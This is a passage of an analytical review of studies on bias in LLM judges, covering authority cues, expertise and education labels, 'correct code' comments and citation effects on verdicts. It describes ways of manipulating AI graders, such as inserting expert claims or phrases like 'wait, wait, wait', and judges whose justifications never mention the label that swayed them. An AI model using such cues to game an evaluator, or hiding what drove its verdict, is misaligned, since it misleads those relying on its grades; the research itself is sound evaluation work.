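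The results for the second pair are less favorable to reasoning. R1-70B lost 32 points in history and 26 in psychology, against 17 and 6 for Llama 3.3, and did better than Llama only in chemistry. However, R1-70B's losses are hard to interpret because its accuracy varied so much between tests. In history, it scored 0.75, 0.61, 0.53 and 0.31 without a cue in the study's four tests, and the lowest of these is close to its 0.29 with the authority cue. In math, it scored 0.37 without a cue in one test and 0.38 with the authority cue in another. Randomness in the model's output is too small to explain such swings over three runs of 100 questions, so something else must have differed between the tests.

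Wang and colleagues' authority results do not support their conclusion that reasoning models are more robust than ordinary ones on factual questions. Averaged over the four subjects, the two reasoning judges lost about 16 points and the three ordinary judges about 14. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, lost the least, at 6 or 7 points. The comparison of R1 and V3 supports a narrower claim, that reasoning protects a judge when it leads the judge to the right answer.

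### A professor on the serfs

Wang and colleagues print an example of R1, a reasoning model, deferring to a claimed expert. Their text calls it a chemistry question, but it is about the long-term effects of Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of the serfs. The prompt adds that, according to a Professor Johnson of Harvard, the answer is that agriculture declined because serfs abandoned farming.

R1's reasoning begins with a sound objection to that option, which is that most serfs stayed in the countryside, tied to the land until they had bought it. It also includes reasonable points in favor of four other options. It then says the professor's title gives the claim "an air of credibility". After going back and forth between the professor's standing and the evidence, R1 chooses the professor's option but states that it is not confident.

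The study presents this as a correct initial judgment overridden by authority. But in the printed trace, R1 raises a correct objection and then abandons it, without ever settling on a different answer. The trace is also a summary with labels added for each stage, and one chosen example cannot show how often this happens. The migration case in *Grounded but Not Immune* is similar, and a second model that reviewed that reversal classed it as over-trust.

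### Did references prompt closer checking?

The gain on Emerton-DPO is odd because a reference attached to the wrong answer should either mislead a judge or have no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt the judge to verify the answer more thoroughly. The gain should be checked before it is explained, since some of it may not be real.

GPT-4o's accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with a reference as the authority cue, the largest gain of any judge. But its accuracy was about as high without any cue in the tests of the other three biases (0.76, 0.78 and 0.80). Similarly, the average for all five judges rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with the authority cue, but was 0.73, 0.69 and 0.75 without a cue in the other tests. Most of that 8-point gain could come from an unusually low starting point.

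GPT-4o's robustness rate of 0.86 raises a further doubt. It means that 14 verdicts in 100 changed, and accuracy also rose by 14 points. If both figures come from the same runs, every changed verdict went to the better answer. That would be surprising for a judge that reversed 7 or 8 verdicts in 100 on a plain rerun in CALM. The figures may come from different runs, because the two measures are incompatible elsewhere in the study. When Wang and colleagues moved the correct answer to second place on Py-DPO, V3's accuracy rose by 19 points while only 7% of its verdicts changed, which is impossible in a single set of runs with two options.

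R1's gain of 13 points is harder to dismiss, because R1 scored at least 8 points higher in accuracy with the reference than it did without a cue in any of the other tests. If its robustness rate is right, about 17 in 100 verdicts moved to the better answer and 4 to the worse one.

Closer checking and a penalty for references would both raise accuracy when the reference is on the worse answer, but only a penalty would lower it when the reference is on the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues tested both placements on GPT-4o, using questions from the same collections. Its accuracy was 0.62 without a reference, 0.75 with one on the worse answer and 0.48 with one on the better answer. A penalty explains these results, and closer checking does not. Nobody has tested R1 with the reference on the better answer, but a penalty is the more likely explanation there too.

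### Facts, preferences and the form of the cue

The study cannot establish that authority misleads judges about facts but not about preferences, because the authority cue changed along with the kind of question.

In the printed preference example, the question is which song the Rolling Stones were playing when a man was stabbed at the 1969 Altamont concert. Both answers name "Under My Thumb", and the better one adds an explanation. The shorter answer carries the cue, a bracketed reference to a book called *Principles of Information Verification*, which has no apparent connection to the Rolling Stones. In the factual example, a named Harvard professor states which option is correct. Unlike the book reference, this is testimony about the answer, so a judge unsure of the history has some reason to accept it. The preference example also has only two options, while the factual one has ten.

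Two of the study's other tests help separate these explanations. One told the judges something irrelevant, such as that an answer "will go hiking this weekend". The fake reference did not change more verdicts on average than this remark on any of the four preference sets. On the factual sets, the authority cue changed 21 to 29 more verdicts per 100 than the remark. So the mention of a professor had a large effect beyond distraction, while the book reference may have done little more than distract the judges.

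The other test used a claim that most people favored a wrong answer, and it had the opposite result. Average accuracy fell by 17 to 38 points on the preference sets, but by no more than 4 on the factual ones. Factual questions therefore do not always make judges easier to sway. The judges may have given weight to whichever source would know the answer, such as most people for a question about preferences or a historian for a question about history. Testing this would require using the same cues on both kinds of question, with the same number of options.

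The split also seems to contradict the earlier Bradley–Terry argument that judges are easiest to sway when two answers are close in quality. Preference pairs are often close, while an exam question has one right option and nine wrong ones. CALM adds references only to preference data, so its results cannot resolve this.

Within each kind of question, however, the results fit the idea well. Lukassen and colleagues found that across all their cues, typed decision models changed their verdicts most often on Emerton-DPO, where both answers come from versions of GPT-4. The models changed their verdicts least often on Py-DPO, which pairs tested code with code from weaker open models, and the odds of a change there were 0.4 times those on Emerton-DPO. In Wang and colleagues' authority test, Emerton-DPO also had the lowest average robustness rate of the four preference sets, at 0.86, while the other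 three ranged from 0.90 to 0.92.

On the factual sets, judges were more robust in subjects where they were more accurate. Average accuracy without the cue rises from 0.55 in chemistry, through math and history, to 0.77 in psychology, and the robustness rate rises in the same order, from 0.44 to 0.74. Some of this pattern is noise, because a judge that is guessing will also change its answer on a rerun. But it suggests that robustness depends on how clearly one option seems better to the judge. Even when an exam question has an objectively clear answer, several options may look equally good to a judge that cannot solve it.

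### Newer reasoning judges

The 2026 rerun of CALM includes two judges whose reasoning cannot be turned off, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lukassen and colleagues set both to low effort. The other three 2026 judges ran without hidden reasoning, but all five wrote a short explanation before the verdict.

| Judge | Hidden reasoning | Excess, reference on worse answer | Excess, reference on better answer |
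|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 32 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 9 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | off | 14 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 12 | 26 |

The figures are per 100 verdicts. The two reasoning judges are the most and the least affected when the reference is on the worse answer. When it is on the better answer, where a penalty does harm, all five judges are about equally affected. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.94 with the reference on the worse answer and fell to 0.27 with it on the better one, a wider swing than any other judge's. Low-effort reasoning evidently does not stop a judge from penalizing references. More effort might, but the Anthropic's Opus result in *To Jev or Not to Jev* gives little reason to expect that.

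These are all preference questions. For factual questions, the closest recent evidence is the TruthfulQA test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. Even gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, made many errors there. Each judge's reasoning was left at its default setting, so the test doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, compared four reasoning models with seven ordinary ones on exam questions in math, law and medicine. A line after each question said which answer someone favored. They report that the reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others. The most closely matched pair is two versions of Olmo 3.1 32B. When a professor endorsed a wrong answer in math, the reasoning version lost 16.9 points and the ordinary version 16.5. When a physician did so on one of the medical sets, they lost 28 and 26 points, respectively.

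But the reasoning models in this experiment did not reason, because Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options, before it could write anything. This makes the measurement exact and repeatable, and it shows that training a model to reason does not by itself make its immediate answer more resistant. The experiment did not test what happens when the model works through the problem first, which is what protected R1 in math. The Olmo models also got only 28% and 32% of the math questions right under these conditions before any endorsement, so neither had much knowledge to help it resist.

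Comparing one model with its reasoning on and off is a fairer test. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did this for several biases, including answer order, claimed majorities and irrelevant remarks, but not authority. Judges resisted each of these biases better with reasoning on. Results for one cue may not carry over to another. *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias* tested cues that imitate careful thought and found reasoning judges more prone to them overall than ordinary judges. They did better on factual tasks and worse on subjective ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers shifted DeepSeek's models toward the second. A judge trained on long chains of reasoning may have learned to treat whatever follows such a phrase as the considered conclusion.

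## How far does a claim of expertise move a verdict?

The Harvard professor in Wang and colleagues' exam questions backed a particular option. Most claims of expertise give a judge less information, only that an expert wrote or checked the answer. These claims appear in a label beside the answer or in a sentence inside it.

### Labels beside the answer

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to choose the better of two labelled answers and briefly explain why. They took 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They used the four source labels described earlier (expert, human, LLM and unknown), then swapped the two answers' labels.

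The table shows the percentage of times the judge picked the first answer when that answer had the first-named label, minus the percentage when the labels were swapped.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini-2.5-Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over Unknown | 18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Human over Unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
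| Human over LLM | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| LLM over Unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when that answer had the expert label and 44% when the second answer had it. The expert-labeled answer therefore won 62% of comparisons when it came first and 56% when it came second, an average of 59%. In general, a difference of d points between the first answer's two rates means the favored label wins an average of 50 + d/2 percent of comparisons.

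With 100 pairs, a difference of 18 points is well beyond chance. A difference of 3 to 7 points could easily be chance unless nearly all the changed verdicts went the same way. But all twelve comparisons without the expert label fit the same order, with human first, then LLM, then unknown, so that order is probably real.

The evidence for ranking experts at the top is weaker. Neither judge compared an expert's answer with an ordinary human's, so the ranking rests on the gap between 18 and 7 points, for one judge on one set of questions. The study also reports no verdicts without labels, so some of the 18 points may be a penalty for the other label, which says that the answer "was generated by an unknown source" and could make any reader wary. Later work, such as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), nevertheless repeats the full hierarchy as a finding. Mammen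 and colleagues did find a hierarchy when they varied an endorser's expertise over four levels, but their models were answering exam questions, not judging answers.

Gemini's results on the stories don't fit a simple ranking of the labels. If each label had a fixed value, the gap between human and unknown would be roughly the sum of the other two gaps, or 27 points, but it was 6. The labels also changed how often Gemini picked the first story. Averaged over both arrangements of the labels, it did so 82% of the time with human and unknown labels, but only 56% of the time with LLM and unknown labels. That 26-point difference is larger than any of the label preferences in the table. The labels seem to affect how strongly Gemini favors the first story, as well as which author it favors.

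### "Educated" and "uneducated"

In 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the experiment to six judges and added age, gender, ethnicity and education labels to the earlier source and date labels. For the expert label, they again report only the 18-point result for GPT-4o. On ELI5, the human label had a 6- or 7-point advantage over the LLM label for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. The education labels had much larger effects.

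| Judge | Educated over uneducated, ELI5 | Educated over uneducated, LitBench | Justifications mentioning the label, ELI5 | Justifications mentioning the label, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 8 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 14 | 19 | 3.5% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 35 | 58% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 | 74 | 76% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32 | 65 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36 | 46 | 7% | 5.5% |

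The average is about 31 points for the explanations and 41 for the stories. Qwen's 74 points mean that the story with the "educated" label won 87% of the time.

By comparison, gender labels moved verdicts by between −6 and +4 points and ethnicity labels by between −3 and +8, with no consistent direction. Attaching a label therefore does little by itself, and the effects of education are far too large to be noise. Developers may have trained their models to ignore gender and ethnicity, though, so this is not a perfect control. Labels unrelated to status can also matter. On ELI5, GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as written in 2025 over ones labelled 1950 by 30 points, more than the expert label gained.

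One of the two answers always has the "uneducated" label, so the experiment cannot separate a reward for education from a penalty for the lack of it. A negative label may shift verdicts more than a positive one, as the experiments on code below suggest.

All six judges are old by late-2026 standards. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer ones with a subtler label, the author's name in a file name. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each rated the writing of four human-written documents from 0 to 10, with 152 ratings for each combination of document and name. The names were people's or AI models', and none suggested expertise. Changing the name moved scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average.

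Some individual documents showed larger effects than the averages. For the extract from a popular book, changing the name moved Sonnet's average score by up to 0.85 points. In a second experiment on 90 texts written by LLMs, only about 18% of the label-related variation in Sonnet's scores came from a preference that held across texts, compared with about 63% for the other two judges. The rest depended on the combination of text and label. An expert label with a small average effect could likewise have large effects on individual texts that cancel out.

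### Judges that don't mention the label

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of written justifications in which the judge mentions the cue. In *The Silent Judge* it was zero for every label and both judges, who cited only qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. In the 2026 experiment, judges again almost never mentioned whether a human or an LLM had supposedly written the answer. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned education when judging explanations but rarely when judging stories, even though Qwen's verdicts on stories depended more on the label.

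The acknowledgment rate is a poor measure of honesty because it counts every justification, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. On ELI5, Qwen mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its justifications, but swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Judges that mention a label more often are not necessarily less biased, since Qwen mentioned education more often than any other judge and was also the most affected by it.

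Exchanging the labels changed at least 18 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts, but someone who reads its justifications to look for bias will not find the expert label in them. The prompt probably contributes to this omission, because it asks for a brief explanation of why the response is better, and authorship is not a quality of the response. DeepSeek-R1 did discuss the professor's title in its longer reasoning about the emancipation of the serfs.

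Ye and colleagues described judges as more open about references, though their printed example does not support this. A judge might still be more likely to mention a reference than a label, because the reference is part of the text it assesses.

Another method is to check whether a judge's reasons change with the label, whether or not those reasons mention the label. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with *Exercises in Style*, in which Raymond Queneau retells one incident in 99 styles. Judges saw a translated passage by Queneau and an AI version, and chose the one that better matched a named style. Thirteen AI judges picked GPT-4's version 30% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% of the time when they were reversed. The same reversal shifted human readers' choices by 14 percentage points.

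A larger experiment with 14 judges and 14 AI writers compared 5,846 pairs of justifications, each pair written by the same judge about the same two passages with the labels swapped. When both justifications appealed to the rules of the style, 30% of pairs switched sides with the labels, compared with 9% when both appealed to clarity. In the Cockney exercise, one judge praised Queneau's phonetic spelling when the passage was attributed to its true author, while another found it "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written.

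These reversals are partly automatic, since a judge that changes its verdict needs different reasons to justify it. But they do show that a sensible justification is weak evidence that the label had no influence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a more formal test that measures how much both rankings and explanations change when labels are hidden, reversed or replaced by a placebo.

### "A math expert reviewed this solution"

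A writer who wants a better grade usually cannot add a label to the judge's prompt, but can put a claim of expertise in the answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six math benchmarks. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, without giving reasons. The judges then scored the same solutions with an added statement, such as a claim that a math expert had reviewed the solution for accuracy.

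For the four judges in the main results, the claim raised the average score in 18 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Hwang and colleagues report an average increase of 2.49% over the original score among those 18. The original score was usually between 3 and 4, so the increase is about 0.10 points on the five-point scale.

Averaging only the increases exaggerates the effect. If a meaningless sentence raised the score by 2% on half the benchmarks and lowered it by 2% on the other half, the average of the increases alone would be 2%, even though the average change would be zero. Averaging all 24 combinations gives an increase of about 1.5%, or 0.06 points.

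| Judge | Score without the claim, by benchmark | Change with the claim, by benchmark | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.88 to 4.40 | +3.3% to +6.2% | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.02 to 3.70 | +0.4% to +2.2% | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.62 to 3.64 | −1.3% to +2.7% | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 2.58 to 3.29 | −2.3% to +1.8% | −0.03 |

GPT-3.5 accounts for about four fifths of the total increase. Without it, the average increase is 0.02 points, which may be noise. GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the six benchmarks. GPT-3.5 was also the most lenient judge without the claim of expertise, giving these faulty solutions an average of more than 4 out of 5. Some credit for clear writing is reasonable under the instructions, but the judge's failure to penalize the errors matters far more than the 0.19 points that the claim adds.

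Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much less vulnerable to persuasion, but that conclusion covers seven techniques together, including flattery and appeals to pity. For the claim of expertise alone, the average increase falls with size across the five Qwen2.5 models, from 8.6% for the smallest (about 1 billion parameters) through 5.4%, 3.4% and 1.4% to 0.9% for the largest (72 billion). Larger models may be better at finding the errors, which would leave less for the claim to influence.

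Size doesn't explain the differences between model families. GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores on all six benchmarks when the claim was present, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on five, with a drop of 13% on one. These judges may treat an unsupported claim as a warning sign, much as the 2026 judges seem to treat an irrelevant reference. All the solutions were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether these judges would also lower the score of a correct solution accompanied by the same claim.

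In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems and could declare a tie. Adding the expert's approval to the first solution raised its wins from 36% to 41%. The second solution's wins fell only from 41% to 40%, so most of the gain came from pairs the judge would otherwise have declared ties.

### Experts and beginners in code comments

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested claims of high and low status on both correct and incorrect code. They collected 200 programming tasks in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program per task. They removed the original comments and added a single comment at the top of each program. The judges reasoned briefly about the code before calling it correct or incorrect.

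The expert comments said the code worked because, for example, "a professional software engineer prepared this". The beginner comments warned of mistakes. A third comment read only "correct code". A judge swayed by a favorable comment becomes more accurate on correct programs and less accurate on incorrect ones, so overall accuracy can hide the effect. The table therefore shows the change in the percentage of programs the judge called correct, averaged over the five languages and over correct and incorrect programs.

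| Judge | Expert comment | Beginner comment | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2 | −6 | +9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +1 | −4 | +9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1 | −9 | +17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2 | −1 | +25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1 | −4 | +29 |

The expert comment had almost no effect on average, while the beginner comment lowered the figure by about 6 points and "correct code" raised it by 16. Moon and colleagues count authority among the biases that favor a "correct" verdict, but note that judges were relatively robust to it. For three of the six judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash), they found a shift toward "correct" in more than three quarters of cases, though even these shifts were small.

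The difference between the expert and beginner comments is reasonable if it reflects the motives for writing each. A programmer gains from claiming expertise even if the claim is false, but has no such gain from admitting inexperience, so the admission is easier to believe. Status can have a similar asymmetry elsewhere. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of LLM peer review, reports that manuscripts from low-prestige institutions received lower quality scores in every field, despite identical content.

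This reasoning does not explain why "correct code" was so effective, since anyone can write it and the expert comments promised correctness too. Perhaps the judges treated the elaborate promises as boasts and the two plain words as a note from someone who had already checked the program. CodeLlama-34B, a model specialized for code, was an extreme case. When Python programs carried the "correct code" comment, it accepted all of the correct ones and 98% of the incorrect ones. It was already a very poor judge, having accepted 79% of the incorrect programs when they had no comment.

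In Moon and colleagues' published examples for the expert comment and for "correct code", the judge reasoned soundly about a faulty program but still called it correct. As with the labels, a user checking the explanation might find nothing wrong with it.

*Belief in Authority* (2026) criticizes artificially inserted authority cues as unrealistic. That criticism applies more to the label experiments than to this one. Few developers would tell a judge that one of the two answers it is comparing came from an uneducated writer, but programs often contain comments about who wrote them or whether they work.

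### When an expert label is evidence

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of phrases that may bias news readers, counts an appeal to authority as a bias trigger only if the credential replaces the evidence the claim needs. For example, "A leading nutrition expert warns" is a trigger, but a statement by the head of a named study is not if it also gives the study's results.

All the labels and statements above fail that test, since none comes with evidence. An honest label could still be informative, in proportion to how much more often better answers have it than worse ones:

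odds after the label = odds before × P(label | better answer) / P(label | worse answer).

Suppose a website verifies its experts, and the better of two answers is twice as likely as the worse one to have the expert label. A judge that otherwise rates the two answers equally should then favor the labeled one by 2 to 1. If it already favors the unlabeled answer by 3 to 1, it should still favor that answer, but only by 3 to 2. If anyone can add the label, good and bad answers will have it equally often, and the judge should ignore it.

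By this measure, GPT-4o's preference for experts on ELI5 was modest. An answer with the expert label won 59% of the time, so on average the judge treated the label as multiplying the odds by about 1.4. That would be reasonable for explanations of science or history if the labels were accurate, because a judge that can't look things up can't verify every detail. But the judge didn't know where the labels came from, so it was a mistake to trust them.

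The label's effect also depends on what other information the judge has. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges saw other models' answers to TruthfulQA questions. When all those answers were wrong, an authority label raised the judges' endorsement of false statements, as measured automatically, from 0.26 to 0.40. When some or all of the answers were right, the label made almost no difference. Seeing a correct answer may have been enough to counter the label.

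In math and code, the problem and solution usually contain everything needed to check the answer, so a judge that can check it does not need to know the author's credentials. A program that fails a test is wrong regardless of who wrote it. Credentials could be some help to a judge that cannot follow the solution, but that judge should not be grading it.

The "educated" label had a larger average effect on stories than on explanations, though it gives the judge even less useful information about a story. An author's education may be evidence that an explanation is free of errors the judge could miss, such as a false date, but a story has no hidden accuracy of this kind. If the task is to judge the writing, the verdict should be the same whoever wrote it. For Qwen, the label multiplied a story's odds of winning by almost 7, which would be hard to justify even for a question of fact. One likely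 reason for the larger effect on stories is that a judge with no clear standard of quality more often finds two stories close, so the label can decide the verdict.

The author of a story does matter in one case, when a judge is asked to predict how the public will receive it, because readers respond differently to a text when they know who wrote it. The judge should then give a famous name as much weight as readers do. The AI judges in Haverals and Martin's experiment gave authorship two and a half times as much weight as readers did. Prestige itself seemed to matter little, since the effect was about as large when the labels said only "human-authored" and "AI-authored", without Queneau's name, and describing the AI as "award-winning" did not remove it.

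Some standards can be checked even in fiction. One of the exercises forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. The AI judges chose that version 29% of the time when it was labeled AI-written and 64% when it was labeled human-written. One judge praised it for "effectively omitting" the letter. Human readers, by contrast, chose it less often when they thought a person had written it.

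## Do references always help an answer?

In the experiments so far, researchers added a cue to an answer that was already complete. Models also cite sources, usually real ones, as part of their answers. Hou and colleagues examined whether people and LLM judges prefer answers with more citations or a wider variety of sources.

Most of their data come from SciArena, a website where researchers ask scientific questions and vote for the better of two AI-written answers. The site finds 30 relevant passages in the scientific literature, gives them to both models, and tells the models to cite nothing else (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SciArena*). The first voters were 102 researchers, mostly graduate students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers.

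Hou and colleagues took 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter picked a winner. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a similar collection in which 31 PhD-level annotators compared answers from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. Four LLM judges then compared the same pairs in both orders. Unlike the voters, they could not open the cited sources. Three were general models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, was trained specifically to choose between answers. The judges' instructions listed "appropriate use of citations" among the things to assess.

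### Separating citations from length and content

Answers with many citations also tend to be longer and cover more ground. If they win more often, the citations may not be the reason. Hou and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates how much each feature contributes when the others stay the same:

log odds that answer A wins = b₁ΔD + b₂ΔN + b₃ΔT + b₄ΔL + b₅ΔU + adjustments.

D is the diversity of the cited sources, N the number of citations, T their average age, L the length of the answer, and U the share of its content that the other answer lacks. Each Δ is A's value minus B's, measured in standard deviations so that the effects are comparable. The adjustments give each answering model, type of question and subject its own baseline. Without them, a strong model that cites a lot would make citing look more useful than it is.

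Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the citations, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers scores 2 whether it cites each of them once or twice. If one paper gets five of eight citations and the other three get one each, the score falls to 1.55.

Under this definition, a higher count with the same diversity mostly means that the answer cites the same sources again. A citation to a new source usually raises both measures, so its predicted effect combines the two coefficients.

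### What people and judges preferred

The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning on SciArena. Effects marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Diversity of sources | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
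| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

People and judges both preferred more varied sources, though the evidence for people is weak (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5 points). People also preferred fewer citations overall. Llama showed a mild preference for fewer citations and Skywork a strong one, while the other two judges showed no clear preference. The average age of the sources had no significant effect on the preferences of people or judges.

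The judges' preference for diversity is three to four times as strong as people's, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they overvalue citations. Their preference for unique content is also two to four times as strong. The ratio of the diversity effect to the content effect is 0.42 for people and 0.34 to 0.77 for the judges. A single model applying one consistent standard would produce larger effects than 102 people with different tastes, even if it gave the features the same relative weights. The three general judges clearly differ from people on length.

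Skywork's penalty for repeated citations resembles a result in *Style Outweighs Substance*, where references halved an answer's score. But Skywork's penalty did not replicate on ResearchQA, where the estimate was −2.3 points and not significant.

People's preferences did carry over to ResearchQA, where greater diversity raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 11.7 points and a higher count lowered it by 6.5. People also penalized mismatches, such as a "[7]" in the text with no seventh entry in the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. None of the four judges significantly penalized them, with estimates between −2.3 and +1.2. The judges' lack of access to the sources cannot explain this, because a mismatch is visible in the answer itself.

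The ResearchQA figures need caution because the sample is small and the regression does not adjust for which model wrote each answer. The same two models wrote every pair, so if the weaker model also produced more mismatches, people's dislike of its answers could look like a dislike of mismatches.

An LLM judge can have similar preferences to researchers on average without being a good substitute for them. Zhao and colleagues tested LLM judges on 2,000 SciArena votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, picked the voter's choice 65% of the time. In a separate check, a second expert in a related field agreed with the first voter 82% of the time.

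### Damaged reference lists

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the ResearchQA pairs. They randomly chose one answer in each pair and damaged its reference list without changing the text of the answer.

Shuffling the words in each reference's title or giving wrong publication years lowered the judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping web addresses among the references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, a significant drop only for Gemma and Skywork. A reader can easily see that a title is scrambled, but may have to open a swapped address to notice anything wrong.

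Even when a judge had preferred an answer in both presentation orders, scrambling the titles in that answer made the judge choose the other one in at least one order 36 to 46% of the time. The experiment did not include a control with a harmless edit of similar size, so some of these changes may be a reaction to any alteration.

Wrong past years hurt every judge's chosen answer 3 to 9 points more than future years did, even though a future date is impossible. A judge may not be able to tell what year it is, or a wrong past date may conflict with what it learned about the paper in training or make the research look outdated. The result is hard to interpret because Hou and colleagues state elsewhere that citations in ResearchQA have no dates, and they don't explain what the new years replaced.

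Damaged references are therefore worse than intact ones for these judges. The experiment doesn't show that intact references are better than none, since every answer kept its reference list.

### Why did the public prefer more citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding that people prefer fewer citations. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes from the public on answers by AI systems that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209 in a Bradley–Terry model. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in citations on the study's normalized scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

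Whether citations were relevant to the claims seemed to matter little. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model read the cited web pages and decide whether they supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so either kind would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Arena, which runs the website, attributes the effect to references making an answer feel credible even when users don't click on them.

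Much of the disagreement with Hou and colleagues comes from which variables each study controls for. The Search Arena figure appears to come from a regression that includes the number of citations but not the answer's length or the diversity of its sources. Longer answers also won more often in Search Arena, with a coefficient of 0.334, so some of the effect attributed to citations may be due to length. Some may also be due to source diversity, which Hou and colleagues measure separately.

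The estimated effect of citation count on SciArena votes depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.039, equivalent to raising an answer's chance of winning a vote from 50% to 51%. Hou and colleagues, using a subset of votes from the same site, found a negative effect after holding source diversity, length and content constant. The two results are compatible if voters like answers that draw on more sources but dislike repeated citations of the same ones.

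A high citation count also means different things on the two sites. On SciArena, both models work from the same 30 passages, so a longer list of citations does not mean that the model found more material. In Search Arena, each system does its own search. The version of Perplexity's sonar-pro that retrieved more web content cited more sources and won 64% of its comparisons, while the version that retrieved less won 58%. The regression adjusts for each system's overall strength, but an answer with many citations may still come from a search that went well.

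These differences do not explain why the two groups treated irrelevant citations so differently. On SciArena, the coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones, which would lower an even chance of winning a vote to 46%. SciArena's voters were researchers with some training in the task, judging questions close to their own work, so they could more easily notice that a paper did not fit the claim.

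The Search Arena result on relevance is also less certain than the similar coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27, suggest. With about 800 conversations, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.14. Answers with more cited claims also tend to be longer, which could raise both coefficients. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate preference for supporting citations, but not with a strong penalty for irrelevant ones like SciArena's.

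With the number of citations held constant, Search Arena users tended to favor answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject answers that cited Wikipedia, so prestige does not seem to drive their preference. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet.

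### Natural citations and invented ones

These correlations don't show what would happen if someone added an invented reference. In natural answers, the citations vary with the content. A model that compares five methods may cite five papers, and a judge may prefer the answer because of the comparison. If an experimenter adds five invented papers to an answer about one method, the judge sees the citations without the comparison. The regression controls for content only by measuring how closely one answer's wording matches the other's in meaning, so it can't account for everything a careful writer does besides citing.

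The data also contain few cases like the ones that matter here. SciArena's models could cite only papers the site had retrieved, and most of those were at least loosely related to the question. The regression describes the effect of citing one more of these papers, so it may not apply to a reference as different from them as an interview with Nelson Mandela about nestlings.

An experiment with people avoids this problem by assigning the citations at random. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot up to ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages found by searching for the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions.

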